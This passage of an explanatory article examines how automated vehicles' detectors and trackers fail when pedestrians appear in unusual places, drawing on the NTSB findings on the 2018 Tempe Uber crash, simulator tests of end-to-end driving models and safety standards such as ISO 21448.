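Now suppose that in a quarter of encounters the pedestrian is somewhere unusual, and the detector misses them in 96% of frames. In the other encounters, it misses them in 8%. The average is still 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.30, but the probability of ten misses in a row is

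0.25 × 0.96¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.08¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

That is 17%, or roughly 28,000 times the first figure. On real roads, far fewer than a quarter of encounters happen in unusual places, but the problem remains even when such places are rare. If only one encounter in 1,000 had the high miss rate, the average miss rate would be about 8%, and ten misses in a row would still happen in about 7 encounters in 10,000. Someone who knew only the average and assumed that misses were independent would expect ten in a row in one encounter in 80 billion.

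When a detector misses a person because of their surroundings, the cause of the miss persists. A person standing in a motorway lane still has the same barriers and asphalt around them a tenth of a second later. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector's errors are likely to repeat when the same object appears twice in identical surroundings. Misses caused by one-pixel shifts should come and go as the car moves.

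A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) takes 1.7 seconds to go from 100 metres to 50 metres from a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's height in the image doubles in that time. Detection should depend less on the surroundings when the figure is larger and clearer, so context dependence may often delay detection instead of preventing it.

A delay in detection can be enough to cause a crash. A car travelling at 108 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 79 metres to stop. It stops in time if it detects a pedestrian 100 metres away, but if it doesn't detect them until they are 50 metres away, it hits them at about 73 km/h.

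### What a tracker can do about a miss

A tracker joins detections of the same object into a path and keeps the object for a while when the detector misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system approaching a stopped car, in which the tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row and five more lead to a crash. In the invented example, 14 consecutive misses would happen about 5 times in 100 million if misses were independent, but 14% of the time if they were concentrated in a quarter of encounters, which is only slightly less than the 17% with four fewer frames.

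A tracker can continue a road user's path only after the detector has found that road user at least once. If the surroundings keep the detector from ever finding a pedestrian, the tracker will miss the pedestrian too.

Trackers can compound missed detections by assuming that they are independent. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a lidar-based detector lost a car for three timesteps, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. Before the misses, the tracker's estimate of the probability that the car existed was 99.9%. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent and have a probability of 5% each, its estimate falls to 11% after three of them. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate only falls to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent misses helps a vehicle keep track of a car it has already detected, but the detector still has to detect the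 car first.

Simulations also suggest that long gaps in detection are especially dangerous. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that when a car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and that the length of the gaps mattered much more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of simulated highway runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the controller's input for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, while the controller was treating it as newly detected.

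A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, has to connect errors in single frames with errors over time. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula for this connection that can vary with driving conditions. For example, multiplying the miss rates of successive frames might be acceptable when detections flicker, but not when a person's surroundings cause the misses.

### Lidar, radar and obstacles without a label

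Radar measures distances with radio waves, and lidar does so with a laser. These measurements don't depend on whether an object is in its usual setting, since a person reflects laser light on a motorway just as on a sidewalk. But software has to turn the reflections into detections, and if that software was trained on recordings of ordinary streets, it may depend on context just as the camera's detector does.

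*Resolving Class Imbalance Problem for LiDAR-based Object Detector by Balanced Gradients* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2022) provides indirect evidence of this. Developers often train lidar detectors on scenes into which they have pasted the laser points of road users from other recordings. Lee and colleagues kept a pasted object only if it was in a plausible place, such as a pedestrian on a sidewalk or a car on a road. On KITTI, this raised the score of one detector, PV-RCNN, from 79.2 to 83.3 for cyclists, but only from 75.3 to 75.5 for pedestrians. A second detector, PointPillars, gained 1.8 points for cyclists and 0.5 for pedestrians.

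Better placement should not help a detector that ignores an object's surroundings. However, careless placement can also put a person behind a wall, where no laser beam could reach. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) avoids this by allowing objects only where the beams can pass, so some of the gain that Lee and colleagues found may come from removing physically impossible examples.

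Their filter also removes every pedestrian pasted onto a roadway, although these examples could teach a detector to find people in the road. Testing on KITTI would hardly reveal that loss, because its images show ordinary streets.

A more direct way to remove the dependence is to detect obstacles without identifying them. If several laser points are well above the road surface in the vehicle's lane, a simple rule can mark that space as occupied and make the vehicle slow down. The rule doesn't rely on learned patterns of where people usually stand, so it can't fail in the same way when someone is in an unusual place.

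The vehicle may still react late, because its sensor records few points from distant objects. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 0.7 metres apart at 100 metres, so only two or three hit a standing adult. Requiring more points before reporting an object would reduce false alarms but also delay detection.

### How the Tempe crash happened

Even if the sensors register a person, the vehicle has to predict where the person will go. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the system detected.

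| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
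| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the test vehicle's path |

The NTSB calculated that the vehicle would have stopped before reaching Herzberg if it had braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the sensors first detecting her. But the system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no known movement as she walked across the road. It predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane.

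The system also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg as one, so it could not make this prediction for her.

This was a design assumption in classification and prediction, not a demonstrated shortcut in a detector. In one sentence, the NTSB attributes even the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, but it lists the wrong labels and the missing goal as separate limitations in its analysis. Investigators did not test whether the same software would have labelled her correctly on a crosswalk. The bicycle could also have confused the classifier.

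When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. By then, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system's limit of 7 m/s², and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The system instead sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

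The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking that might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed,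 and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

### Tests of whole driving models

End-to-end driving models learn to turn sensor data into a driving plan, so the surroundings can affect detection, prediction and braking together. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving models in the simulator CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or pedestrians walking in the lane. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with full information about the scene succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them could be driven safely.

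The table shows some of the largest drops. The score combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score and has a maximum of 100.

| Change | Model and its input | Ordinary route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians walk along the car's lane | SimLingo, one camera | 98.5 | 19.7 |
| A wall blocks the road | TransFuser++, camera and lidar | About 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks lack their main warning sign | TransFuser++, camera and lidar | 33.2 | 0 |
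| Roadworks lack their traffic cones | PlanT 2.0, true object positions | 100 | 0 |

The test with pedestrians in the lane comes closest to putting a road user in an unusual place. SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases and often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. But the test also requires unfamiliar behaviour, because the car has to follow people at walking pace or overtake them safely. A model could detect the pedestrians perfectly and still not have learned to do this.

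Lidar did not solve the problem. In one scene, an obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model returned no bounding box for it. In another, the model detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. TransFuser++ had the best overall score of the learned models on the changed routes, so lidar may have helped, but the models differ in many other ways.

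The result for PlanT 2.0 is especially useful because this model receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so no detector could have missed the roadworks. The model had apparently learned to change lanes when it encountered cones, and did not do so when only the large warning remained. A driving system can therefore depend on the things that usually appear with an object, even if its detections are perfect.

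These models learned from a simulator with a limited set of objects and situations, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. Rendering new scenes from real recordings would bring the test closer to real driving. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) does this for camera images, and can take a vehicle that was moving in the next lane and place it, stationary, in the test car's path. Each new image depends on how the test car has responded, so the test covers braking as well as detection.

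Ordinary scores may not reveal such failures. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that common measures of planning accuracy depend mostly on the car's own motion and change little when the model receives no images. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

### Investigations in 2026

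Recent investigations of automated vehicles cover failures to respond to stopped vehicles and obstacles, but they don't establish context dependence as the cause. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of the company Avride in May 2026. The investigation covers 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some vehicles failed to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and some hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

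A vehicle that fails to avoid an object partly in its lane may have missed the object because of its unusual placement, or may have detected it and misjudged the gap. Avride's recall in August covered 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance. This description of their behaviour does not establish whether they had detected the other traffic.

International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether a software fix worked, after Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. A robotaxi could do this because it fails to detect the bus or its signals, or detects them but applies the wrong rule. A school bus at the side of a street is also in its usual setting, so an unusual context may not explain these incidents.

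### Unusual places as triggering conditions

A vehicle that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously even when nothing in it is broken (ISO, 2022). The international standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles*, distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the intended behaviour is inadequate, from performance insufficiencies, where the system does not perform well enough.

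These insufficiencies become dangerous under particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, describes these in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* as conditions in a driving scenario that start a reaction by the system and may lead to a hazardous event. If a detector misses people in motorway lanes, a pedestrian there would be the triggering condition, and the detector's reliance on the surroundings would be the performance insufficiency. Uber's failure to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks was closer to an insufficiency of specification, so the same triggering condition can expose different weaknesses in different vehicles.

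Transplant tests can help find triggering conditions. Researchers could paste the same pedestrian into thousands of road scenes and look for places where the detector misses a large, clear figure that it finds on a nearby sidewalk. They could then keep the pedestrian at the same spot on the road throughout a sequence of frames and run the tracker as well. The generator of Buburuzan and colleagues edits camera and lidar data together, so it could extend the test to lidar.

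The miss rate in such a test is not a crash rate, because pedestrians in unusual places are rare on real roads and the steps after detection must also fail for a crash to happen. In its simplest form, the model in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates vehicle-level failures by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of a dangerous situation. This form assumes that misses are equally common at all speeds.

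Context dependence makes a single miss rate misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a vehicle fails to detect one pedestrian in 100 in time, and one encounter in 10,000 involves someone in its lane. Multiplying these rates gives one dangerous failure per million encounters. But if the vehicle misses half of the people in its lane, the true rate is one in 20,000, or 50 times higher. A transplant test can suggest that the miss rate differs for people in the lane, but estimating the crash rate would also require data on how often people are there and how often the other sensors detect them.

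Recorded drives can confirm a suspected failure if they include a similar case, and so can track tests with a dummy. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, a standard Volvo of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

If a vehicle fails to brake for a dummy in the place that the transplant test identified, its developers can add training data, change the sensors or keep the vehicle off such roads. If it does brake, they still need to find out why. The detector may have missed the pasted pedestrian only because of the editing, or it may have missed the dummy too, and the vehicle braked because its radar detected the dummy.
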